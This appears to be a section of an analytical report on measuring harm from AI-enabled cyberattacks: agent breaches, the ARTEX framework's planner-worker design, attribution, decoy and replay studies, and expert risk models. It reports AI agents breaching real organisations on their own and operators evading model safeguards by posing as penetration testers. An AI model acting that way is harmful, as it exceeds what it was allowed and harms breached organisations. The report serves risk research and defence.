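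None of the agents was trying to make money, so the damage they caused is a poor guide to what a criminal would cause. A ransomware gang with administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems would have looked for data to encrypt or sell. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents also chose victims for reasons no criminal would share, such as a coincidence of names.

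### What the incidents can establish

There have now been several confirmed breaches, and even one is enough to show that a model's hacking ability extends beyond exercises. Models that do well in tests can breach some real organisations without a person directing the attack.

A low score on a hard test doesn't show that a model is safe, either. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, yet an early version of it had broken into real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped breach Hugging Face, didn't solve Zero Energy in any of its runs. Cyber ranges and RAND's challenges give an agent a fixed target, whereas an agent on the open internet can try thousands of targets and attack the weakest.

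The incidents don't show how often such attacks would succeed. Unsuccessful attacks are especially easy to overlook. OpenAI says its agents made various failed attempts at exploitation but doesn't say how many. The 9,000 targets that Anthropic's research model scanned can't be used as the number of attempts, because scanning a system falls far short of trying to break into it, and the model stopped after one breach.

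The tests also don't show who could repeat these attacks. All the testers had models without their usual safeguards, and some of these models were unreleased. A criminal with a weaker model might do worse, or might steer it towards profitable victims and do better.

Developers could supply some of the missing figures from transcripts they already hold. For each model, they could publish how many distinct organisations its agents tried to break into and how many they breached. This would give a success rate on real systems to compare with the same model's scores on cyber ranges, although the targets would still not be a representative sample.

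## The attacks of autumn 2026 that used open AI hacking tools

In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published on GitHub a free framework called ARTEX, which uses AI agents to hack into systems. Autumn-27 intended it for authorised tests, but criminals and state-backed groups soon adopted it. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) says the FBI has traced attacks using ARTEX back to at least August.

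These attacks are real-world outcomes, which proxy tasks can only approximate. But the public record of them is incomplete, and it mixes confirmed facts with official assessments and press reports.

### How ARTEX works and how far it spread

ARTEX has no AI model of its own. The operator connects it to one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and gives it a target and a goal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) summarises Microsoft's description of what happens next:

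1. A goals model divides the goal into objectives that ARTEX can verify.
2. A planner agent chooses the next step, based on what ARTEX has learned about the target.
3. A worker agent carries out the step with ordinary hacking tools, and the planner uses the result to choose again.
4. A reporter agent sends the operator the findings, with instructions for reproducing them.

Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October, but other people had already copied it. The security company Infrawatch had counted more than 130 variants by late November. A Chinese company, ThreatBook, claimed ownership that month and began selling a commercial version, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Microsoft doesn't link ThreatBook to the attacks.

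Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with a publicly visible ARTEX console. About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which leaves roughly 815 that look like separate deployments. The security company Check Point counted 1,608 live consoles at about the same time.

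Neither figure measures the number of attackers or attacks. A console may belong to a legitimate tester, and a criminal can attack hundreds of organisations from a single console. Consoles behind a firewall don't appear in the scans. On 155 of the machines (10.6%), Censys found at least one other tool that it classes as a threat. That share is hard to interpret because the list of threats includes ScopeSentry, an asset-discovery and vulnerability-scanning platform that Autumn-27 also maintains.

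### What is known about the main attacks

Attacks on companies are better documented than attacks on governments. From late September to early October, someone used ARTEX and Claude against South Korean financial institutions and stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. Later in October, Microsoft linked ARTEX to a campaign that compromised customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' IT. Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state.

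Press accounts of the same FBI notice disagree about how many ConnectWise customers the attackers reached. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 customer accounts. Human Events' *EU hit by cyber attack after FBI warning* (2026) quotes the notice as describing "attempted sign-ins" to that many accounts. If the sign-ins were only attempted, most of them may have failed. A direct quotation is usually better evidence than a paraphrase, so it would be unwise to treat the figure as a count of victims.

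Other figures may have fewer independent sources than they seem to. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports the FBI's count of more than 1,600 consoles, which closely matches Check Point's count. The FBI, Microsoft and the Cloud Security Alliance all mention attackers who gained privileged access in under three hours, and they may be describing the same intrusion.

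KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) is the most useful guide to the attacks on governments. It separates what officials have confirmed from what they have only stated. The table also includes the attack on the European Commission. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* relays Politico's reporting on that attack.

| | European Commission | UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) | Government of Canada |
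|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The Commission took several applications offline and has found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff as a whole | Online services are down, payments continue, and the department has found no evidence so far of customer data loss | The government detected unauthorised activity in its networks and took an export permit system offline until 28 November |
| Official assessment of AI's role | An unnamed EU official said that some actors misuse such tools and have targeted the Commission | Ministers believe that AI tools enabled the attack | The activity "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools |
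| Press reports | The attackers used ARTEX, and staff and medical reimbursement systems were disrupted for ten days | Some internal systems are working again | None that adds to the assessment |
| AI tool officially named | No | No | No |

Some headlines overstate the link between ARTEX and the attack on the Commission. TechRadar cites CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, for the link, but adds that nobody has confirmed an attribution. CERT-EU's own news summary describes several threat actors "around the world" who use ARTEX and doesn't mention the Commission. Flash.gr's *Τι είναι το Artex που ανησυχεί τόσο την Ευρωπαϊκή Επιτροπή* makes the strongest claim, reporting that investigators clearly concluded that the hackers had used ARTEX. That may be right, but no official has said so publicly. Human Events dates the attack to 22 October, two weeks after Autumn-27 withdrew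 the code, so any attackers who used ARTEX must have had a copy.

Officials have been inconsistent about AI's role in the DWP attack. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that later in the same answer he said the government was confirming AI's role. Downing Street kept to the weaker wording. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the government has not publicly identified the tools and warns against treating its assessment as a completed forensic finding. The only connection between this attack and ARTEX is the timing.

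At both the Commission and the DWP, much of the visible disruption came from their own decision to take services offline as a precaution. The DWP moved 1,400 staff to answering phones. A test that scores an attack by the data or passwords it captures would miss this kind of loss.

### Old weaknesses, attacked faster

The NCSC published its guidance on these attacks, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises its findings. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the weaknesses were not new, and the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. However, attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, and were happening on a larger scale.

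Attackers mostly exploited badly protected APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data), default or leaked passwords, and configuration mistakes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Microsoft found no new techniques. In one of its cases, an AI agent took five minutes to go from searching GitHub for leaked secrets to taking data from a company's online vault for passwords and keys.

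The FBI focuses more on people with little expertise, who it says can now carry out complex attacks. Both agencies can be right, because a tool may add nothing to what a competent criminal can do and still let a novice do the same, as RAND's rerun with Claude Code suggested. The agencies would still disagree about how many new attackers to expect, and the published evidence doesn't show how many ARTEX users were novices.

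#### What AISI's ranges leave out

AISI's ranges test a different part of an attack from the one where these tools are strongest. A model starts The Last Ones inside the network, and the router mistake in Zero Energy gave models a similar advantage. The autumn attacks targeted internet-facing systems. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026), citing the NCSC's annual review, reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: exploiting a public application, phishing, misusing a valid account or exploiting a remote-access service. All four are ways of getting into a network, so the ranges have a gap in content validity at the stage where most incidents begin.

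The ranges also score depth, meaning how far a model gets into one network, whereas ARTEX users benefit from breadth. If each target gives an attacker the same independent chance p of success, then:

chance of getting into at least one of N targets = 1 − (1 − p)^N

An agent with a 1% success rate would probably look harmless in a cyber range, because it would fail all ten runs about 90% of the time. If it attacked 300 organisations, it would have a 95% chance of getting into at least one. That chance would be lower if the targets shared the same defences, since one failure would then make others more likely.

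Test designers could measure breadth by giving a model a fixed budget to attack a thousand small simulated organisations and counting how many it compromises. Each organisation could be much simpler than Zero Energy. Flaws would be about as common as they are on the real internet, and the hard part would be deciding how common to make each one.

Depth still matters, because a few attacks spread from one victim to many others through suppliers. But AISI's results for the strongest models reveal little about the models used in these attacks. According to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), Check Point found ten misconfigured ARTEX consoles that exposed their full databases, and DeepSeek's Flash models appeared most often on them. The FBI attributes these models' popularity to their balance of capability and cost, and to the lack of observable guardrails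 when an operator presents the work as penetration testing. When Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards triggered on one console, the operator switched to Chinese models. Predicting attacks from test scores therefore requires scores for the cheap, permissive models as well as for the best ones.

The same databases show why findings are a poor measure of harm. One campaign against cryptocurrency targets had 292 objectives, and its agents exchanged 400,791 messages without further prompting from the operator. They reported 230 findings and earned nothing. The agents sometimes mistook a successful server reply for a theft, much as ARTEMIS mistook "200 OK" for a login on the university network. The victims may still have paid for repairs, but valuing each finding at the cost of a typical breach would greatly overestimate the damage.

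### How investigators infer that an attacker used AI

The best evidence comes from the attacker's side, such as the attacker's own server or the records of an AI company whose model the attacker used. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 through its own records. Check Point had to infer little because it could read operators' instructions in the ten exposed databases, but most victims have only their own logs.

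Officials cite speed more than any other sign of AI use, but ordinary automation can also be fast. In one of Storm-0940's campaigns, Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute, a rate that a simple script can reach. Stronger signs of AI are bursts of varied requests, rapid retries and moves from one stage of an attack to the next at machine speed. Microsoft notes that ARTEX does not hide this behaviour by default, although its users can and do change superficial clues such as their internet address.

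Such signs may not last. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* warns that future frameworks may focus more on stealth. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an analysis written before ARTEX appeared, adds that attackers could imitate or suppress the behaviour investigators look for. Investigators might then mistake a slow, careful AI agent for a person.

Knowing which tool was used also doesn't reveal who used it. CrowdStrike, an American security company, judged with moderate confidence that the attacker in South Korea was a Chinese speaker with a financial motive. It based this partly on the fact that ARTEX was developed in China, which is weak evidence because anyone could download the tool. CrowdStrike also cites Chinese-language prompts, which are better evidence, though an attacker could fake them.

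### Why "AI-enabled" doesn't mean that AI made the difference

An attack is AI-enabled if the attacker used AI for any part of it, even if the harm came from manual work. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a case in which the attacker had a DeepSeek model search for targets and their vulnerabilities, find tools to exploit them and launch attacks by itself. The confirmed impact came from exploitation that the attacker carried out by hand. AI may have saved the attacker days of searching, or may have led to victims that a manual search would have missed. The forensic record can't show which, because nobody observed the same attacker working without AI.

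AI can also greatly increase the number of successful attacks while making little difference to whether a given attack works. In an invented example, a gang working by hand can attack 20 organisations a month and gets into 10% of them, or two. With an AI framework, it attacks 400 and gets into 5%, or 20. It breaches 18 more organisations a month, even though a competent person could have exploited every flaw it used. The NCSC's finding that the tools add no new capability is therefore compatible with a large uplift.

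Counting AI-enabled attacks can also overstate uplift. If criminals who would have attacked anyway switch from older tools to ARTEX, the number of AI-enabled attacks will rise even if the total doesn't. A rise in AI-enabled attacks is evidence of uplift only if the attacks would not otherwise have happened.

### How better detection can look like more attacks

The number of AI-enabled attacks on record depends on much more than the number that take place:

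recorded attacks = actual attacks × share noticed × share in which investigators recognise AI × share reported

Suppose that 1,000 AI-enabled attacks take place every month and victims notice half of them. Investigators recognise AI in 10% of the attacks that victims notice, and 40% of those recognised cases reach the authorities, who therefore record 20 a month. If published warnings raise the recognition rate from 10% to 40%, the authorities will record 80 a month, even though attackers' behaviour has not changed.

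Part of the rise the NCSC saw may have come from investigators learning to recognise ARTEX. On 22 September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had issued security updates at record rates since June but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and the FBI then told defenders about ARTEX, and by 24 November the NCSC had seen a marked rise. An investigator who would have recorded an intrusion as ordinary scanning in August might well have attributed the same intrusion to ARTEX in November.

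Better detection is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), and several companies have seen them in their own investigations. The NCSC could estimate how much of the rise is real by searching logs from the spring and summer for the patterns it now recognises. This would work only if organisations have kept those logs and the patterns identify older frameworks as well as ARTEX.

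Under-reporting makes every such comparison harder. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. Even a prominent victim may reveal little. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible for the DWP, would not commit to disclosing the full scope, origin and cost of the attack because he thought too much detail could help other attackers. A planned British law would require providers of essential services to report serious incidents within 24 hours. The law would improve the record but would probably produce another apparent rise in its first year.

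### Replaying the tool on a copy of the breached system

Investigators could rebuild a breached organisation's systems on an isolated network, as they were on the day of the attack, and run ARTEX against the copy many times. AISI's exercise on a copy of its research platform suggests that the tokens would be cheap, although preparing the copy would take skilled staff. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes how ARTEX records each goal, step and discovered flaw in a database. Investigators who have obtained that database could give the same model the attacker's instructions.

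Estimating uplift requires a second set of runs in which people attack the same copy with conventional tools and no AI. If ARTEX got in 18 times out of 20 and the people got in 17 times, AI probably didn't decide whether the attack succeeded, though it may have cut the time from days to hours. If the people got in only three times, AI probably mattered a lot.

This design assumes that the copy includes everything that affected the outcome, and that the people in the comparison are about as skilled and persistent as the attackers. The second assumption is harder to defend when nobody knows who the attackers were, but testers could at least report results separately for novices and professionals. They would also have to use the versions of ARTEX and the model from the time of the attack, since a newer model might succeed where the original would have failed.

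A replay also starts from a system that attackers are known to have breached, so it will overstate how often the tool works elsewhere. Investigators could correct for this by also copying the systems of similar organisations that ARTEX failed to breach, if those organisations noticed the attempt and were willing to help.

### Setting decoys for AI agents

A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake system that no legitimate user has a reason to contact, so nearly all its traffic comes from attackers, scanners or researchers. Agents that favour speed over stealth should be easy to catch this way. Ireland's national cyber agency expects such agents to interact with decoys, and the NCSC advises organisations to plant false credentials where only an intruder would look.

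Amazon has already used decoys to collect detailed evidence. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoys posed as services that run AI models from 3 October to 5 November, and that agents from ARTEX campaigns sent the decoys requests containing records of the agents' own operations. In the largest campaign, agents stole credentials for AI models and used them to pay for the search for more credentials. Another campaign used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

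Decoys are especially useful for counting attempts, which capability tests don't measure. A research team could place identical decoys on hundreds of randomly chosen internet addresses and leave them unchanged for a year. Any rise in the AI-driven attempts they recorded could not come from victims becoming more alert or more willing to report. The team could also vary one feature at a time, for example by leaving a password exposed on half the decoys, to learn which weaknesses the agents exploit.

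Using decoys to study attacks assumes that attackers treat them like real organisations. Agents that scan everything may do so, but a group that selects its victims carefully will not visit a decoy with no valuable data. Amazon's sensors are also biased towards agents looking for access to AI models, and would miss an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines. Decoys also can't measure losses, because attacks on them do no real damage.

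### Comparing organisations before and after a tool's release

Researchers could also compare organisations that ARTEX can easily attack with others that it can't. They would record each organisation's exposure before July 2026, such as how many login pages and old services it had on the internet, and then compare changes in the two groups' breach rates:

estimated effect = (change among exposed organisations) − (change among less exposed organisations)

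If the share breached per quarter rose from 2% to 5% in the exposed group and from 1% to 1.5% in the other, the estimated effect would be 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting the other group's change removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as a general improvement in detection.

This comparison assumes that, without ARTEX, breach rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. That may not hold, because new AI models and rival frameworks appeared in the same period and would also have put exposed organisations at greater risk. Censys found the framework CyberStrikeAI on 70 of the machines that ran ARTEX, so researchers may not be able to tell which tool was responsible even from the attackers' own servers. The study might therefore measure the effect of agentic frameworks in general better than the effect of ARTEX. Researchers could test the assumption by checking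 whether breach rates in the two groups followed similar trends in the year before ARTEX's release.

Supply-chain attacks would instead make the estimated effect too small. A company with nothing exposed can still suffer a breach through a supplier such as ConnectWise, and such breaches would raise the rate in the comparison group. Researchers could reduce this error by recording how attackers got in or by grouping companies that share a supplier.

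Researchers should also fix the start date before looking at the breach data, or they could choose whichever month gives the most striking result. ARTEX came out in July, the FBI found attacks from August, and Infrawatch saw intrusions surge in October but ARTEX servers rise sharply only in early November. If the number of servers measured criminal use, the surge in intrusions would seem to have come before the increase in use that caused it. A few busy operators may have caused the October surge, and publicity may then have drawn in imitators, researchers and curious programmers.

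Breaches are rare, so a study like this would need many organisations. By the formula used for the RAND trial, detecting a rise in the breach rate from 1% to 1.5% with 80% power would take about 7,700 organisations in each period, and more with the comparison group included. The NCSC's Early Warning service works at roughly that scale: it notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in the year to August 2026. Its records could be a starting point if the NCSC applied the same detection rules to the months before and after ARTEX appeared.

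## Risk models that turn test scores into estimates of harm

Governments and developers have to judge how dangerous a new AI model is long before anyone can count the losses from attacks that use it. Some analysts therefore build risk models, which extend the formula for expected harm into a chain of estimates that starts from a test score. The method has four steps:

1. Choose one kind of attack, such as ransomware against small firms.
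2. Estimate how many attackers would attempt it without AI, how often each would try, how likely they would be to succeed at each stage, and how much a success would cost the victim.
3. Estimate how each of these quantities would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular test task.
4. Multiply the quantities with and without AI, and compare the results.

The third step is the hardest, because no data link the ability to solve a hacking puzzle to the number of ransomware gangs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses expert elicitation instead. This is a structured way of collecting experts' estimates, and the nuclear industry uses it too. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has applied elicitation to cyberattacks twice.

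### What five experts made of Cybench

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single stage of an attack, in which a criminal group has used phishing emails to get into a large American company and now needs working malware. The researchers told the experts to assume a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure that professional forecasters had produced for another study.

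The experts then looked at five Cybench challenges. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success if that challenge was the hardest its AI model could solve. They had 15 minutes per challenge, including a discussion in one of two groups. The table shows the final estimates of the five experts who covered every challenge:

| Time the fastest human team took | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
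|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

The 58% average for the hardest challenge is not close to any expert's view. Group A thought many gangs lack technical skill, so an AI model that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that a CTF isolates one technical problem, while real malware has to deal with many connected ones. It also thought few criminals know how to use an AI model well. That last point has weakened since, because RAND's rerun with Claude Code needed only simple prompts.

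The groups disagreed about whether Cybench measures the right ability, so a more precise Cybench score would not have settled their disagreement. Discussion may also have made the five experts' opinions less independent. One member of Group B wrote that it had persuaded them to think less about how hard a challenge was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

### A year of ransomware without AI

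SaferAI's second and much larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It gives a full set of baseline estimates for one of them, in which a criminal crew of about ten people attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees. The crew breaks in through a flaw in an internet-facing application, steals data, encrypts the firm's files and demands a ransom.

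To estimate the number of such crews, the researchers started with about 700 affiliates, the individuals and groups who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. They assumed that about 200 of these are ten-person crews and that 40% of those crews attack firms of this size, which leaves 80. They assumed 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, which leaves 32, and 29% of those 32 get in by exploiting a vulnerability, which leaves about 10.

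Some of these percentages are uncertain. Other sources cited in the study find data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. If 80% of the crews both stole and encrypted data, the estimate would be nearly 20 crews, and expected harm would double.

The number of attempts is also uncertain. The researchers estimated 150 attempts a year per crew from the staff time an attack takes, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from the income a crew would need to stay motivated. They settled on 200.

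Their most likely values for the chance of success at each stage, assuming that the earlier stages have worked, are:

| Stage | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Break in | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain wider permissions | 70% |
| Explore the network | 85% |
| Move to other machines | 65% |
| Collect data | 90% |
| Keep remote control | 90% |
| Get the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% |
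| Get the victim to pay | 30% |

The first nine values multiply to 6.4%, so ten crews making 200 attempts each would carry out about 128 successful attacks a year, and about 38 victims would pay. If each paid the roughly $100,000 that these crews aim for, the ransoms would total $3.8 million. Victims' recovery costs, which the risk model counts separately, would add to that total.

This calculation uses only the most likely values, but the plausible ranges are wide and lopsided. The number of crews runs from 1 to 40 and the attempts per crew from 75 to 500, at the 5th and 95th percentiles. For such quantities, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, whose average is:

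average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If we treat the percentiles as rough end points, the averages are 13.5 crews and 229 attempts per crew. Multiplying them gives about 3,100 attempts a year, compared with 2,000 from the most likely values.

The researchers used Monte Carlo simulation to carry the full range of each quantity through to the result. A computer draws a value for every quantity from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results show both the total's average and its uncertainty.

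### How a Bayesian network uses a test result

In the diagram of a Bayesian network, each quantity is a node and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the benchmark results to the number of attackers, the attempts, the stages and the loss. If B is the relevant benchmark result, the chance that an attack succeeds is:

P(success) = P(stage 1 | B) × P(stage 2 | stage 1, B) × P(stage 3 | stage 2, B) × …

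The vertical bar means "given". P(stage 2 | stage 1, B) is the chance that an attacker who has completed stage 1 and has an AI model with result B will complete stage 2. The stages don't have to be independent, as long as the experts estimate each stage's probability assuming the previous stage succeeded.

A small invented network shows how evidence changes the estimate. Suppose testers are 70% sure that an AI model can solve a hard task. An attack that uses the model's help succeeds 60% of the time if the model can solve the task and 30% of the time if it can't. The estimated chance of success is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30%, or 51%. If a new test shows that the model can solve the task, the estimate rises to 60%.

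An attack's outcome can also change the estimate of what the model can do. If an attack that used the model succeeds before anyone has run the new test, the chance that the model can solve the task rises from 70% to 82% (0.42 / 0.51). SaferAI's networks are built to calculate overall success and can't do every calculation of this kind. For example, they can't use the success of one stage to estimate how likely another stage was to succeed.

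*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends Bayesian networks because they can combine benchmarks, experts' attempts to misuse a model, and other kinds of evidence. It finds that most developers define their danger thresholds by what a model can do, with weak links to evidence of harm. Few of these thresholds contain numbers. The AI company Magic has one that does, which a model crosses if it cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold, either for finding unknown vulnerabilities or for breaking critical infrastructure.

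A developer with a good network could instead define a threshold by harm. It might restrict any model with more than a 5% chance of adding £100 million a year to losses, and estimate that chance from the share of simulations in which the added losses exceed £100 million. That share would depend heavily on rare, catastrophic attacks, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge are hard for people to estimate intuitively.

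### Adding AI to the estimates

SaferAI's second study used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. The researchers had to turn each benchmark score into the hardest task that an AI model could solve, which was awkward because models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best agent on BountyBench solved five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers added up these ranks and rated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

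Nine of the 43 human experts invited estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small firms. Each had to provide 50 estimates, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range for each one. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then revised them.

They disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of crews, and the disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some argued that AI couldn't remove the main barrier to new crews, which is getting a ransomware supplier to accept them. One supplier, LockBit, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to skip the supplier and use old ransomware code that anyone can find. Many also doubted that a hacking benchmark could show how well an AI model would negotiate a ransom.

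For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. When they tested this method on the ransomware case, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total harm much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The results for the other eight attacks may therefore be too low.

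With the AI models of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine cases, most in phishing by amateurs. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts predicted that current AI tools would sometimes slow or mislead skilled attackers. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which can lower an average by itself. For example, narrowing the range for the number of crews to between 5 and 15 would cut the PERT average from 13.5 to 10, even though nobody has argued that AI would reduce the number of crews.

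The researchers also estimated the harm from a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and found it significantly higher. Anthropic's Mythos can now solve every task in Cybench. Cybench scores therefore can't distinguish Mythos from a stronger model, so SaferAI's risk models need harder tests to remain useful for new AI models.

### Updating an estimate after three incidents

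Incident records can correct experts' estimates even when there are only a few incidents. The usual starting point is the Poisson formula, which gives the chance of seeing k incidents when the expected number is m:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, so 3! is 6. The formula assumes that incidents happen independently.

In an invented example, experts expect about two serious AI-enabled incidents a year but aren't sure. A Gamma(2, 1) distribution can represent this belief. It has an average of 2 and carries the same weight as having seen two incidents in one year. Updating it takes only addition and division:

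new average = (2 + incidents seen) / (1 + years observed × share detected)

Suppose defenders detect three incidents in the next three months. If they detect every incident that occurs, the new average is 5 / 1.25, or 4.0 a year. If they detect only half, it is 5 / 1.125, or 4.4 a year.

The detection rate seems to matter little here only because the experts' initial belief dominates the result. Without that belief, three incidents in three months would mean 12 a year, or 24 if defenders missed half. With a much weaker initial belief, such as Gamma(0.2, 0.1), which also has an average of 2, the new average would be 9.1 if defenders detected every incident and 14.2 if they detected half.

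The new estimate is also very uncertain. With full detection and the original belief, the 95% range runs from 1.3 to 8.2 incidents a year, which is too wide for a government to budget for exactly four.

### Testing two hypotheses with the same incidents

The same three incidents can also help to choose between two risk models. Suppose that one predicts high risk, with four serious incidents in the period, and the other predicts low risk, with one. If defenders detect everything, the Poisson formula gives:

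- *High risk:* e^(−4) × 4³ / 6 = 19.5%
- *Low risk:* e^(−1) × 1³ / 6 = 6.1%

Three incidents are therefore about 3 times as likely under the high-risk model. Someone who initially thought the two models equally plausible should now be 76% confident in the high-risk one.

If defenders detect only half of all incidents, the models predict 2 and 0.5 detected incidents instead of 4 and 1:

- *High risk:* e^(−2) × 2³ / 6 = 18.0%
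- *Low risk:* e^(−0.5) × 0.5³ / 6 = 1.3%

The ratio is now about 14 to 1, so the same person should be 93% confident in the high-risk model. The evidence is stronger because three detected incidents would be very surprising if only one incident was expected and defenders usually missed half of all incidents.

Mistaken attribution can reverse the result. If defenders detect every AI-enabled incident but also mislabel, on average, one ordinary attack as AI-enabled in the period, the high-risk model predicts 5 recorded incidents and the low-risk model predicts 2. Recording 3 incidents would then slightly favour the low-risk model, by about 1.3 to 1.

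The verdict therefore depends on the assumed detection rate and on how often investigators mistake ordinary attacks for AI-enabled ones. Analysts should publish the result for several plausible values of both. They should also decide in advance what counts as one incident, because one break-in at a supplier can lead to breaches at thousands of its customers, and those breaches aren't independent.

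### Do the numbers give false precision?

A figure such as 6.4% is the product of nine estimates, not a measurement, and small errors in those estimates compound. If the true chance at every stage were a tenth lower than the estimate, the chance of completing all nine stages would be 2.5%. A policymaker who saw only the final figure could not tell that it was so sensitive to small errors.

The best defense of explicit estimates is that readers can check and correct them. When Murray and colleagues worked out the number of attempts from past successes, they assumed that about 10% of attacks succeed. But their most likely values for the nine stages multiply to 6.4%. With that figure, the same method gives about 550 attempts a year per crew instead of 350. If the study had only rated the risk "moderate", the rating would still have rested on guesses, but outsiders couldn't have seen them, found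 this discrepancy or worked out what difference it makes.

This is a good argument for publishing the numbers, but not for basing decisions on them yet. Critics can correct an inconsistency using only the published figures, but they would need better data, which may not exist, to correct the number of crews. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact results for decisions, and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities.

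### Why experts' agreement isn't validation

A risk model fitted to experts' opinions will reproduce those opinions, whether or not they are right. Agreement between simulated and human experts shows only that the method can imitate human judgement. Experts can also share a mistake, as AISI found in 2026 when progress kept exceeding its forecasts. SaferAI's two studies aren't fully independent either, since at least three participants in the pilot co-wrote the later one.

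Validating a risk model requires a prediction that real events could contradict. SaferAI could publish the range of losses it expects next year and then compare it with actual losses. But nobody records how much firms of 75 to 250 employees lose to ten-person crews that break in through a web application. Even if the predicted total were right, the model might have overestimated the number of attackers and underestimated their chance of success, with the two errors cancelling out.

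Checking each part separately would be easier. Analysts could use decoys to measure changes in the number of attempts, randomised trials to measure how much AI improves success at a given stage, and insurance claims for data on losses. They could then replace the experts' estimates one at a time, starting with those that affect the result most.

The estimated effect of AI on attempts per attacker already looks doubtful. A rise in these attempts was not AI's largest effect in any of the nine cases, partly because the simulated experts thought attackers would fear detection and lack the infrastructure for more attacks. A year later, the NCSC reported that AI tools had made attacks cheaper, faster and larger in scale. The NCSC didn't separate more attempts by each attacker from a growing number of attackers, so its report doesn't settle the question, but it is a reason to measure attempts first.

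## OpenAI's Critical rating and the NCSC's advice as decisions based on tests

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact estimates of harm, but developers and governments still have to make decisions in the meantime. Between August and December 2026, two organisations acted on test results without publishing any estimate of losses. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber capability and restricted what the public could do with it. The NCSC advised organisations to review their old risk assessments after two models solved Zero Energy.

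### Four weeks from suspicion to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities require extra safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- *Unknown flaws.* It can find zero-day flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
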